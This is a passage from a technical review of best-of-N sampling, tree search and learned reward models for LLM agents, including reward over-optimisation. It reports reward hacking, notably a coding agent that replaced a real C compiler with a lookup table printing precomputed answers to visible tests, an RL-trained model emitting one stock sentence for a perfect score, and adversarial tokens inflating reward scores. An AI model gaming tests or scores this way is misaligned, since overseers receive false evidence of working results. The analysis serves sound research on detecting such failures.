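$$d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $\alpha$ describes the initial improvement and $\beta$ describes how quickly errors cancel it. Gao and colleagues chose this curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and the curve then accurately predicted results for up to 60,000.

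The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the peak is at about 148 attempts, and ten attempts give 83% of the peak gain. The gain returns to zero at about 24 million attempts. When errors build up this gradually, best-of-N declines much more slowly than in the 1% example.

Larger reward models and more training data both improved true scores. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. The experiments covered single answers to prompts, and the "true" score also came from a learned model, so these results may not apply to agents.

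There is less evidence that results decline for agents. In the clearest case with a learned reward model, results on planning games with AgentRM's implicit model eventually fell as Xia and colleagues added attempts.

### Why a large N can hurt

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out how much damage an imperfect reward model can do. They assume that the attempts are independent, that true rewards and scores lie in a fixed range (here 0 to 1), and that the reward model's average squared error on the base model's attempts is $\varepsilon^2$.

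Best-of-N can make any particular attempt at most $N$ times as likely as it was under the base model. The average squared error among returned attempts is therefore at most $N\varepsilon^2$, and the average error at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{N}$. Leaving out constants, the returned attempts fall short of a better policy by at most

$$\frac{C\log(1/\varepsilon)}{N} + \varepsilon\sqrt{N}$$

$C$ measures how rare the better policy's attempts are under the base model. If the better policy produces only the agent's successful attempts, and the agent succeeds 20% of the time, $C$ is 5. The first term shrinks as the search finds better attempts, while the second grows as it finds more of the reward model's errors.

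In the 1% example, suppose the reward model gives the misleading attempts a score of 1 when their true reward is 0. Then $\varepsilon^2$ is about 0.01 and $\varepsilon$ is about 0.1, so the second term reaches 1, or complete failure, at a hundred attempts. The actual failure rate at that point is 63%. The bound describes the worst case, and Huang and colleagues prove that results on some tasks do get worse at about this rate.

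Other tasks don't, because $\varepsilon$ is an average and doesn't show where the errors are. Two reward models can have the same average error, but only the one whose errors are among its top scores will cause a decline.

Huang and colleagues also tested four learned reward models, which chose among 8,192 answers from Phi-3-Mini, a small language model. On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, the smallest reward model (1.4 billion parameters) first raised accuracy but ended 5.6% below the base model. The largest (7 billion) ended 13.1% above it. Of the 12 combinations of reward model and problem set, 10 still beat the base model at this very large $N$. Accuracy may have already peaked in some of them, but it seems to fall below that of a single attempt only when the reward model is rather poor.

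### Rising, falling and rising again

Khalaf and colleagues studied how the expected true reward changes as $N$ grows. They assume independent attempts without tied scores, and convert scores to percentiles so that the base model's scores are uniform between 0 and 1. Their theorem states that the expected true reward changes direction at most once, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call this result the inevitability of reward hacking, but only one of these four cases is the familiar rise and decline.

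The theorem is stated for any bounded true reward, which is too broad. Suppose attempts scored between the 50th and 90th percentiles succeed, as do the top 0.1%, and all others fail. Best-of-N then succeeds 61% of the time with three attempts, 5% with fifty and 63% with a thousand, so the success rate rises, falls and rises again. The theorem does hold if true reward changes direction at most once as the score rises, as in the 1% example. Seeing a single peak in the curve doesn't rule out better results at larger N.

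### Coding agents and visible tests

Running tests doesn't remove the problem if the tests are incomplete. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) had coding agents write 30 programs, from a small parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests combined these features as a real user would. For a database, the visible tests covered joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, and a hidden test could require all three in one query.

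Zhao and colleagues compared a tree search, a single chain of revisions, and a chain that kept the best version so far. The outer search ran each agent repeatedly and used the share of visible tests passed as its score, so it relied on executed tests rather than a learned reward model.

Every agent came close to passing all the visible tests. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the pass rate was 43 to 48 percentage points lower on hidden tests than on visible ones, whichever search it used. Longer searches didn't close the gap, and the worst cases (the 90th percentile) often got worse as the search continued.

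In the clearest case, the agent wrote a genuine C compiler of 7,900 lines early in a tree search. It passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later the agent wrote a 2,900-line lookup table that recognised the test programs and printed answers it had computed in advance with an existing compiler. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. As in the 1% example, a rare failure outscored every genuine attempt, and the search chose the table over the real compiler.

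Deliberate cheating of this kind was rare. More often, an agent wrote parts that worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap between visible and hidden pass rates as reward hacking, which seems too broad. Combining features is harder than implementing them one by one, so an unfinished program written without cheating will also have a gap. The growth of the gap during search is better evidence of over-optimisation than its size.

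An earlier study by the same team, included as an appendix, shows the growth more clearly. Agents rewrote code for graphics processors to make it faster. The score was how fast each piece ran in isolation, while the true measure was how fast a whole model trained with the new code. The gap between apparent and real success rates grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100.

### Fluent but wrong reasoning

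Learned process reward models have weaknesses that a search could exploit. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested such models for mathematics from the Skywork and Qwen families. When the researchers rephrased a solution, the scores rightly stayed almost the same. But when they inserted a false assumption into the reasoning, the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model lowered its score by only 0.15 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The Qwen model lowered its score by 0.78 on average but still missed the error in many cases.

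The researchers then used the reward models' gradients to find strings of tokens that would raise the scores of wrong solutions. With 100 added tokens, the average score from a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model rose from 0.24 to 0.95, and the same string also worked on new problems. The score from the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model rose only from 0.29 to at most 0.35, and the attack failed on Qwen. An agent sampling ordinary text is very unlikely to produce such a string, so this test measures the worst case.

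In the last experiment, reinforcement learning trained a small language model to maximise a reward model's scores. With the smaller Skywork reward model, the score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but the share of correct answers never exceeded 4%. When the researchers rephrased the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics, 43% of the gain in score disappeared. With Qwen as the reward model, the language model learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step", which got a perfect score because it contains no mistake.

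These failures came from training, which can make a rare output common. Search is more limited. If one in a million of the base model's outputs is that sentence alone, best-of-100 will return it at most once in 10,000 runs. However, a base model that often writes fluent but wrong solutions would give best-of-N many such solutions to choose from.

### Sampling less

The cheapest remedy is to reduce $N$, which saves money. In the 1% example, cutting the number of attempts from 100 to 14 raises the success rate from 37% to 83%. Finding the right $N$ requires true results for a sample of tasks.

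The right number also depends on how much data the reward model has seen. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived a limit for $M$ training comparisons and a KL divergence of $K$. They assume that true rewards are independent and normally distributed, and that the comparisons are chosen without knowing them. The achievable gain then grows roughly as

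$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$$

Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, the reward model can no longer reliably guide further search. Since $K$ is close to $\log N$, the best $N$ should grow as some power of the amount of data.

They tested this with learned reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, choosing among up to 8,192 answers. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the true scores. As the data grew from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best gain over all values of $N$ closely followed the predicted curve. A curve based on $\log M$ fitted almost as well for the smallest model, but the returns are small on either curve. Five hundred times as much data raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%.

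### Choosing less greedily

A planner can also keep all its attempts and choose among them at random, favoring those with higher scores. Soft best-of-N does this by giving each finished attempt $i$ a weight of $e^{\lambda R(x,h_i)}$, the same weighting that Yu, Li and Wang tried in beam search. A large $\lambda$ gives ordinary best-of-N, and $\lambda = 0$ gives a uniformly random choice. Suppose a hundred attempts contain 20 successes with a score of 1.0, 79 failures with a score of 0.5 and one failure that the reward model wrongly scores at 1.2. Best-of-N always returns the overscored failure. With $\lambda = 8$, the planner returns a success 76% of the time, because the 20 successes together outweigh that failure. With $\lambda = 1$, the choice is too close to random, and the planner returns a success only 29% of the time.

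HedgeTune, Khalaf and colleagues' method for choosing $\lambda$ or $N$, needs both the reward model's scores and the true rewards for a set of attempts. In a simulation where the reward model was wrong about its top 5% of answers, tuned soft selection beat best-of-N by 10% from about 50 samples onwards. In tests with learned reward models of 44 million parameters, tuning avoided the decline in true reward where one occurred, but where the scores always conflicted with the true reward, the best choice was to ignore the reward model.

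They also propose drawing $N$ at random for each task, which comes very close to the best possible trade-off between score and KL divergence. Success can still decline as the average $N$ grows, so this method needs tuning too.

Huang and colleagues use a more pessimistic rule. Their planner gives no weight to attempts that score below a cutoff and weights the others by how far they exceed it. With a cutoff of 0.8 in the example above, the misleading attempt has a weight of 0.4 and each success has 0.2, so the planner returns a success 91% of the time. Above the cutoff, the weights grow linearly with the score instead of exponentially, which limits how much one overestimate can affect the choice. A setting $\beta$ determines the cutoff, and for any fixed $\beta$ the method's performance guarantee holds however many attempts the planner samples.

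This rule turned the 5.6% loss on GSM8K into a 0.9% gain. With the 7-billion-parameter reward model, it raised the gain on harder mathematics problems from 21.7% to 26.7%, but did slightly worse than best-of-N on GSM8K. Many of the differences weren't statistically significant. Huang and colleagues also picked the best $\beta$ for each case, so a user without true results to tune on might do worse. Both softer rules succeed less often than best-of-N when the top-scoring candidate is right, so they are a poor choice for a planner with only five attempts and a good reward model.

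### More scorers and more tests

An ensemble scores each attempt with several reward models and uses, for example, the lowest score. A bad attempt then scores well only if every model overrates it. If two models each overrate 1% of attempts, independently of each other, both overrate only 0.01%, and a search with 100 attempts has a 1% chance of including one that both overrate. If half of their errors are shared, that chance is 39%.

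Aouad and colleagues cite evidence that ensembles reduce over-optimisation, although according to the title of one cited paper, ensembles "do not eliminate" it. Tiwari and colleagues suggest combining reward models with different weaknesses, but they didn't test this. Each extra model adds a scoring call per attempt, which usually takes little compute compared with running the agent. Models trained on the same data are likely to share many errors, so the extra calls may not help much.

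Executed checks can catch output that reads well but fails. A search can still exploit whatever they don't cover. When Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible set, the gap fell from 35 percentage points to 9 on the database task, but it grew by 25 points on the C compiler and barely changed on several other tasks. Such tests also take work to write.

Asking the agent to look for its own reward hacking did not reliably reduce false improvements. In the graphics processor experiments, a review after each apparent improvement cut the share of false improvements from 78.5% to 59.1%. On a set of algorithm problems, the same review raised the share from 44.1% to 64.8%.

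### Retraining on what the search found

Search is also a good way to find the reward model's worst errors, because it returns failed attempts that the model scores highly. A developer can check the returned attempts, label the failures and add them to the training data. If retraining removed nine in ten of the misleading attempts in the 1% example, success with a hundred attempts would rise from 37% to 90%.

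There is little direct evidence for this. Pan and colleagues' software reward model improved when they added the agent's own attempts to its training data, but those attempts weren't specifically ones that a search had selected. Gao and colleagues used their fitted curves to estimate the benefit of retraining the reward model during reinforcement learning, but did not test the estimate. If training covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, they estimate that the final gain increases by $\beta d \log k$, where $\beta$ comes from their curve for reinforcement learning.

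Retraining also takes the most resources of these remedies, because every round requires new attempts whose true results are known. Each new reward model will have its own errors, which the next search can exploit.

### A measure the search did not see

In the 1% example, 21% of single attempts score at least as high as the successes, and 95% of those are real successes. A developer who tested the reward model on ordinary attempts would therefore conclude that a high score is very reliable evidence of success. After best-of-100, nearly every returned attempt has such a score, but only 37% succeed. The reward model is the same, but best-of-100 has already selected attempts by the score that the developer is using as evidence.

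A reward model that guided the search is no longer an independent check on the result. Someone who oversees an agent by checking the model's scores will see them improve even when the work gets worse. The same problem affects published results such as Agent Q's restaurant bookings, where GPT-4V seems to have both guided the search and judged the result.

Measuring success requires a check that was not used to choose the attempts, such as hidden tests, the website's actual state or human inspection of the result. A second reward model is a weaker check, especially if it was trained on the same data. Developers who use the independent check to choose $N$, $\lambda$ or a stopping threshold should report success on different tasks, because those settings have been fitted to the check's results on the original tasks.

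A random sample of tasks is enough for this check. Inspecting 100 results gives a success rate with a standard error of at most five percentage points. The sample has to come from the attempts the planner returned, at the search budget the agent will use, because a reward model that is safe with ten attempts may not be safe with a hundred.

Independent checks can also miss errors. Zhao and colleagues tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. The compiler passed every program in a suite of more than 900 used to validate professional compilers, but it scored 83.3% on SpecBench's hidden tests, mostly because it accepted invalid programs that a compiler should reject. The professional suite contained only valid programs, so neither the model nor its supervisors had any sign of the problem.

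## How the gains change with stronger base models

Chen and colleagues concluded from ARMAP that weaker base models benefit more from a learned reward model. They suggest that this is because weaker models produce more bad attempts for the reward model to reject. Xia and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion with AgentRM. They trained a reward model on attempts by a Llama 3 8B agent, then used it unchanged for best-of-5 sampling with base models of other sizes, and found that the largest model gained the most.

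| Base model | Greedy | Best-of-5 | Gain in points | Gain relative to greedy score | Share of missing points recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.3 | 19.2 | 2.9 | 18% | 3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.7 | 43.5 | 6.8 | 19% | 11% |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.7 | 61.5 | 8.8 | 17% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 52.1 | 59.3 | 7.2 | 14% | 15% |
| Llama 3 70B | 62.4 | 74.9 | 12.6 | 20% | 34% |

Scores are out of 100 and averaged over nine environments. The 70B model gained about four times as many points as the 1B model. All five models gained 14% to 20% relative to their starting scores, with no clear trend. The last column is probably the most useful for readers who care about the remaining failures, and strong models have an even larger advantage there than in points.

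### Room to improve, and good attempts to choose from

The trend also reverses within AgentRM's own results, depending on the environment.

| Base model | WebShop | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | +11.1 | −2.5 | −3.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +10.9 | +1.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | +4.6 | +16.6 | +1.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | +3.9 | +15.6 | +12.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | +6.1 | +23.5 | +27.7 |

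On WebShop, the two smallest models gained the most, which is consistent with ARMAP's conclusion. Most purchases there earn some credit, so even a very weak agent produces some attempts that are clearly better than others. On ScienceWorld, the 1B model scored only 4.0 with greedy decoding, and the reward model can't select a good attempt if all five are bad.

A simple case shows why both patterns can occur. Suppose an agent succeeds with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, and an oracle chooses among five. The gain over one attempt is

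$$1-(1-p)^5-p$$

The gain is 4 points for an agent that succeeds 1% of the time, peaks at 53.5 points at a 33% success rate, and falls to 5 points at 95%. Stronger models will therefore gain more in a study whose base models are mostly below the peak, and less in one whose models are mostly above it. In practice the peak is lower and flatter, because tasks vary in difficulty and reward models make mistakes.

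Seer, the system for web research agents, shows both trends with the same value model. At each decision, the agent proposes up to 32 actions, a trained simulator predicts what each would return, and the value model scores the predictions. The agent executes only the chosen action. Zhou and colleagues used the same simulator and value model, each built on a 9-billion-parameter model, with agents of very different sizes. They used 200 questions from BrowseComp, a set of difficult web research problems.

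| Agent | GAIA alone (%) | GAIA with Seer (%) | BrowseComp alone (%) | BrowseComp with Seer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 13.6 | 41.7 | 1.0 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.3 | 50.5 | 2.5 | 9.5 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 57.3 | 57.3 | 22.0 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 64.1 | 79.6 | 20.5 | 37.5 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 67.0 | 71.8 | 31.5 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 68.9 | 72.8 | 34.5 | 42.5 |

On GAIA, the gain fell from 28.1 points for the smallest agent to 3.9 for the largest, but on BrowseComp it rose from 6.0 to 8.0. The small agents could already find some of the answers on GAIA but almost none on BrowseComp.

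The two 35B agents don't fit this explanation. They started from similar scores, but the older one gained nothing on either benchmark, while the newer one gained 15.5 and 17.0 points. An agent's score on single attempts therefore isn't enough to predict how much it will gain. The older agent did improve with only four candidates per decision, reaching 62.1% on GAIA and 24.5% on BrowseComp. Using more candidates may have given the value model more chances to overrate a bad action.

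### Why ARMAP found the opposite

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. The pattern ARMAP reports is clear only when the gains are measured against a single sampled attempt, whereas Xia and colleagues measured against greedy decoding. Measured against greedy decoding, ARMAP's best-of-N results show no clear trend, and its weakest and strongest models, Phi and Llama 70B, gained about the same.

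The ScienceWorld results are harder to reconcile. Best-of-N raised Llama 70B's score by 0.1 points in ARMAP and 27.7 in AgentRM, although the model had plenty of room to improve in both. ARMAP's limit of ten actions per attempt may explain some of the difference, and the two studies used different versions of the benchmark.

The reward model probably matters too. ARMAP's had 3 billion parameters and was trained on synthetic failures, while AgentRM's had 8 billion and was trained on true rewards. When Chen and colleagues tried a 13-billion-parameter reward model on the unseen ScienceWorld tasks, it again helped Llama 70B, by 3.7 points, but not Llama 8B or Phi. They conclude that the base model's ability is still the dominant factor. The same results suggest that a small reward model can distinguish a weak agent's good attempts from its bad ones, but that choosing among a strong agent's attempts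 requires a better reward model.

ARMAP also includes one test with a much stronger base model, GPT-4o, which made five attempts at each ALFWorld chore.

| ALFWorld split | One sampled attempt | Greedy | Best-of-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74% | 82% | 84% |
| Development | 88% | 90% | 95% |

GPT-4o's gains over greedy decoding are 2 and 5 points, compared with 12 and 15 for the weaker agent in ARMAP's other ALFWorld test. But GPT-4o had little room to improve on the development tasks, where it failed only 10% with greedy decoding, and best-of-5 halved that failure rate. The paper gives no error bars, and a two-point gain could easily be noise.

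### When the reward model does not transfer

AgentRM raised every base model's overall average, but some individual results got much worse. The largest loss was 31.7 points, when the reward model chose among Qwen2.5 14B's attempts at database queries. When environments are weighted by their number of tasks, this loss lowered Qwen's overall gain by about 2.6 points. Without it, Qwen would have gained more than Llama 8B.

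The reward model raised the scores of the 3B, 8B and 70B Llama models on the same tasks, so the queries weren't generally too hard for it. Qwen was the only base model from another family, and the reward model had learned only from a Llama agent's attempts. It may have relied on some pattern that is associated with success in Llama's attempts but not in Qwen's. Xia and colleagues don't investigate this, and poor sampled attempts could also have contributed.

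The results for AgentGen, a Llama 3 8B agent fine-tuned on synthetic data, are uncertain for a different reason. The paper reports a gain of 5.9 points over a greedy average of 38.6. Elsewhere it gives the greedy average as 42.0, mainly because of a higher ALFWorld score. Measured against that average, the gain would be 2.4 points.

A developer who changes the base model should therefore retest the old reward model in each environment, because average performance can improve even when performance in one environment falls sharply.

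### Moving the search into the base model

Search can also make the base model stronger. A developer runs the search on a set of training tasks, trains the base model on the results, and then lets the agent try each new task in a single attempt, without a planner. The search then uses compute once instead of on every new task.

In 2024, Putta and colleagues trained Agent Q on pairs of actions that the agent had tried on the same page in its tree of attempts. The researchers calculated each action's value by combining the average result of the attempts that passed through it with an LLM's ranking of how useful it looked. A pair became a training example if the two values differed by more than a threshold. Suppose that on a page of search results, clicking Next has a value of 0.7 and opening the first product has a value of 0.2. With a threshold of 0.3, the agent learns to prefer clicking Next.

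The training method, direct preference optimisation, minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(a^+ \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+ \mid s)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(a^- \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^- \mid s)}\right)$$

where $a^+$ is the better action, $a^-$ is the worse one, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model that generated the data. This is ARMAP's pairwise loss with log-probability ratios in place of the reward model's scores. It makes the better action more likely relative to the worse one.

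The table gives the share of restaurant bookings on OpenTable that GPT-4V judged successful.

| Training of Llama 3 70B | Single attempts (%) | With tree search (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.6 | – |
| Imitation of 600 successful attempts | 67.2 | 84.3 |
| Imitation, then preferences between whole attempts | 71.8 | – |
| Imitation, then preferences from the tree, without the LLM's rankings | 75.2 | – |
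| Full Agent Q training | 81.7 | 95.4 |

Imitating successful attempts produced most of the improvement. Training on the search tree added another 14.5 points, and search still raised the fully trained agent's success rate by 13.7 points.

On WebShop, the effect of training was smaller. Training on preferences between whole attempts raised success from 28.6% to 37.5% (the number in the paper's figure) or 40.6% (the number in its text), and training on the tree added only 0.9 points to that. When the agent could use tree search, training raised success by about two points, from 48.4% to 50.5%. Putta and colleagues attribute the small benefit of training on the tree to WebShop's short tasks, where a model can learn which actions mattered from the final result alone.

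### What the 87% and 97% figures measure

Yu and colleagues trained GPT-4o in two ways on the results of their reflective tree search. Imitation learning used only the actions the agent finally took. Exploratory learning used the whole search, written out as one long attempt, including dead ends, page scores and decisions to go back. An agent trained this way therefore produces its own scores as it works.

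In one example, the agent trained this way had to find the latest listing for a coffee maker with a touch screen. The top result for its first query was a sofa. It went back, filtered by category instead, and found the right item without an outside planner.

The researchers tested both versions on the 234 classifieds tasks of VisualWebArena, using text only. The token figures are relative to an ordinary GPT-4o agent limited to five steps.

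| Agent, up to 20 steps | Tokens | Tasks used in training (%) | New tasks (%) | All tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.4× | – | – | 22.2 |
| GPT-4o with tree search | 9.6× | – | – | 32.1 |
| GPT-4o after imitation learning | 2.5× | 80.0 | 12.4 | 31.2 |
| GPT-4o after exploratory learning | 3.6× | 80.0 | 18.6 | 27.8 |

The published paper reports that training kept 87% of the search's performance and reduced compute by a factor of 2.7. Those figures are for exploratory learning, which scored 27.8 against the search's 32.1. The conference abstract by Yu and colleagues gives 97% and a factor of four, which match the results for imitation learning. The two pairs of figures seem to describe different training methods in the same experiment.

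Both totals include the tasks used in training, so neither figure measures how much of the benefit carries over to new tasks. The percentages imply that the imitation-trained agent solved 73 tasks, 52 of which it had trained on. A fair comparison would need the tree search's score on the remaining tasks alone, which the paper doesn't give.

Exploratory learning's lead on new tasks is also less certain than it looks. Imitation learning trained on 65 attempts, but exploratory learning trained on only 35 of them, because the other 30 were too long with the search written out. The totals add up only if the tasks from those 30 attempts count as new for exploratory learning. The search had rated its attempts at these tasks highly, so they were probably easier than average. If the agent solved half of them, its success rate on the other 169 tasks would be 13%, about the same as imitation learning's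 12.4%. However, Yu and colleagues report that exploratory learning benefits more from additional steps on those 169 tasks.

### Agents trained to explore by reinforcement learning

An agent can also learn to explore without copying a search. If backtracking after a mistake often leads to success, reinforcement learning should make the agent backtrack more. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies this mathematically for an agent that must discover a hidden tree without instructions on when to branch or backtrack.

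Some training methods teach a model the form of a search before improving how well it searches. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from 2025 that first learned a format for reflecting on its work and exploring alternatives, then improved through reinforcement learning. An earlier system, Searchformer, learned to imitate a classical search algorithm on Sokoban puzzles, then learned to solve them in fewer steps than the algorithm.

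Evidence from agents that use tools is more directly relevant. *REDSearcher* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised a web research agent's average score on four benchmarks from 47.4 to 51.3, while its tool calls fell from 100.6 to 90.1 per task. An outside planner, by contrast, nearly always uses more compute to get a better result. However, the gain was modest, and supervised training had already made the agent fairly strong.

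Developers can also use tree search during reinforcement learning. *TreeRL* (2025) trains a reasoning model on branching attempts and compares each step with the one before it in the tree, so it doesn't need a separate process reward model. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes a related method, TreePO, that reuses computation shared by branches and cuts the compute needed to generate attempts by up to 43%. The survey still calls this use of tree search a largely open research area. Most of these results are for reasoning problems, where returning to an earlier state is easy.

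### What laboratories disclose

Anthropic reported that, on SWE-bench Verified, an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected itself more often than older models and tried several solutions within a single attempt instead of repeating the same mistake. Some attempts took more than 100 turns. A single attempt by such a model already includes some of the trial and error that Reflexion was designed to add.

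According to its 2025 benchmark notes for Claude 4, Anthropic also ran parallel attempts and selected among them with an internal scoring model, which is best-of-N with a learned reward model. R&D World reports that Claude Sonnet 4 reached up to 80.2% on SWE-bench Verified with parallel computation. The larger Claude Opus 4 scored 72.5% in the standard configuration. The difference gives only a rough idea of the benefit, since these are different models. Separating the scoring model's contribution from that of extra sampling would also require the number of attempts and their coverage.

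The 2026 report on Nemotron 3.5 Super is more specific, giving both the number of attempts and the tournament used to choose among them.

Some products have a mode described as parallel thinking, but you can't tell from the name how the system combines its attempts. A reward model could score them, the system could take a vote, or the base model could read them all and write a new answer. Assuming that such a mode uses best-of-N with a learned reward model would be a guess, and assuming that it uses tree search would be an even bigger one.

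### What a separate reward model can still add

Current models still fail often enough for selection to help. On Senior SWE-Bench, a software benchmark from Snorkel AI (2026), Claude Opus 5 had the top score in July 2026, passing the behavioural tests on 62.1% of tasks in a single trial. Snorkel AI also tracks how many tasks a model solves in at least one of three trials and how many it solves in all three. The gap between these numbers is the share of tasks the model solves in some trials but not all, where a selector could change the result.

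In the Terminal-Bench experiments with five independent attempts, choosing an attempt with the benchmark's tests instead of the model's own judgement added 10.1 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 7.9 for GPT-5.4. These gains give an idea of how much a better selector might help.

A learned reward model would get only part of that. OpenHands' reward model beat a random choice by less than four points when all the attempts came from the same Claude model. A strong agent may also need less help with judging, since Seer's largest agent did slightly better with its own prompted scores than with scores from the trained value model.

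An outside model can also help by suggesting what to try. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) trains a small model to write several detailed ideas for solving a problem. A larger model with fixed weights uses these ideas in its attempts, and the small model is rewarded according to how often the larger one succeeds. On hard mathematics problems, this roughly doubled coverage for the same number of attempts, and it worked with a larger model from another family. However, the training takes a lot of compute, and the method has been evaluated only on mathematics. For a strong agent whose attempts are all alike, such a model might be more useful than a better reward model.

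None of these studies repeats ARMAP's comparison of best-of-N, Reflexion and tree search with a leading 2026 model and the same learned reward model for all three. The evidence for current models comes mostly from choosing among finished attempts, so it doesn't show whether tree search would still have the small advantage it had with 2024 models. A useful test would give each planner the same budget and include one long attempt by the same model as a baseline, because an agent trained to explore may already make good use of extra tokens.
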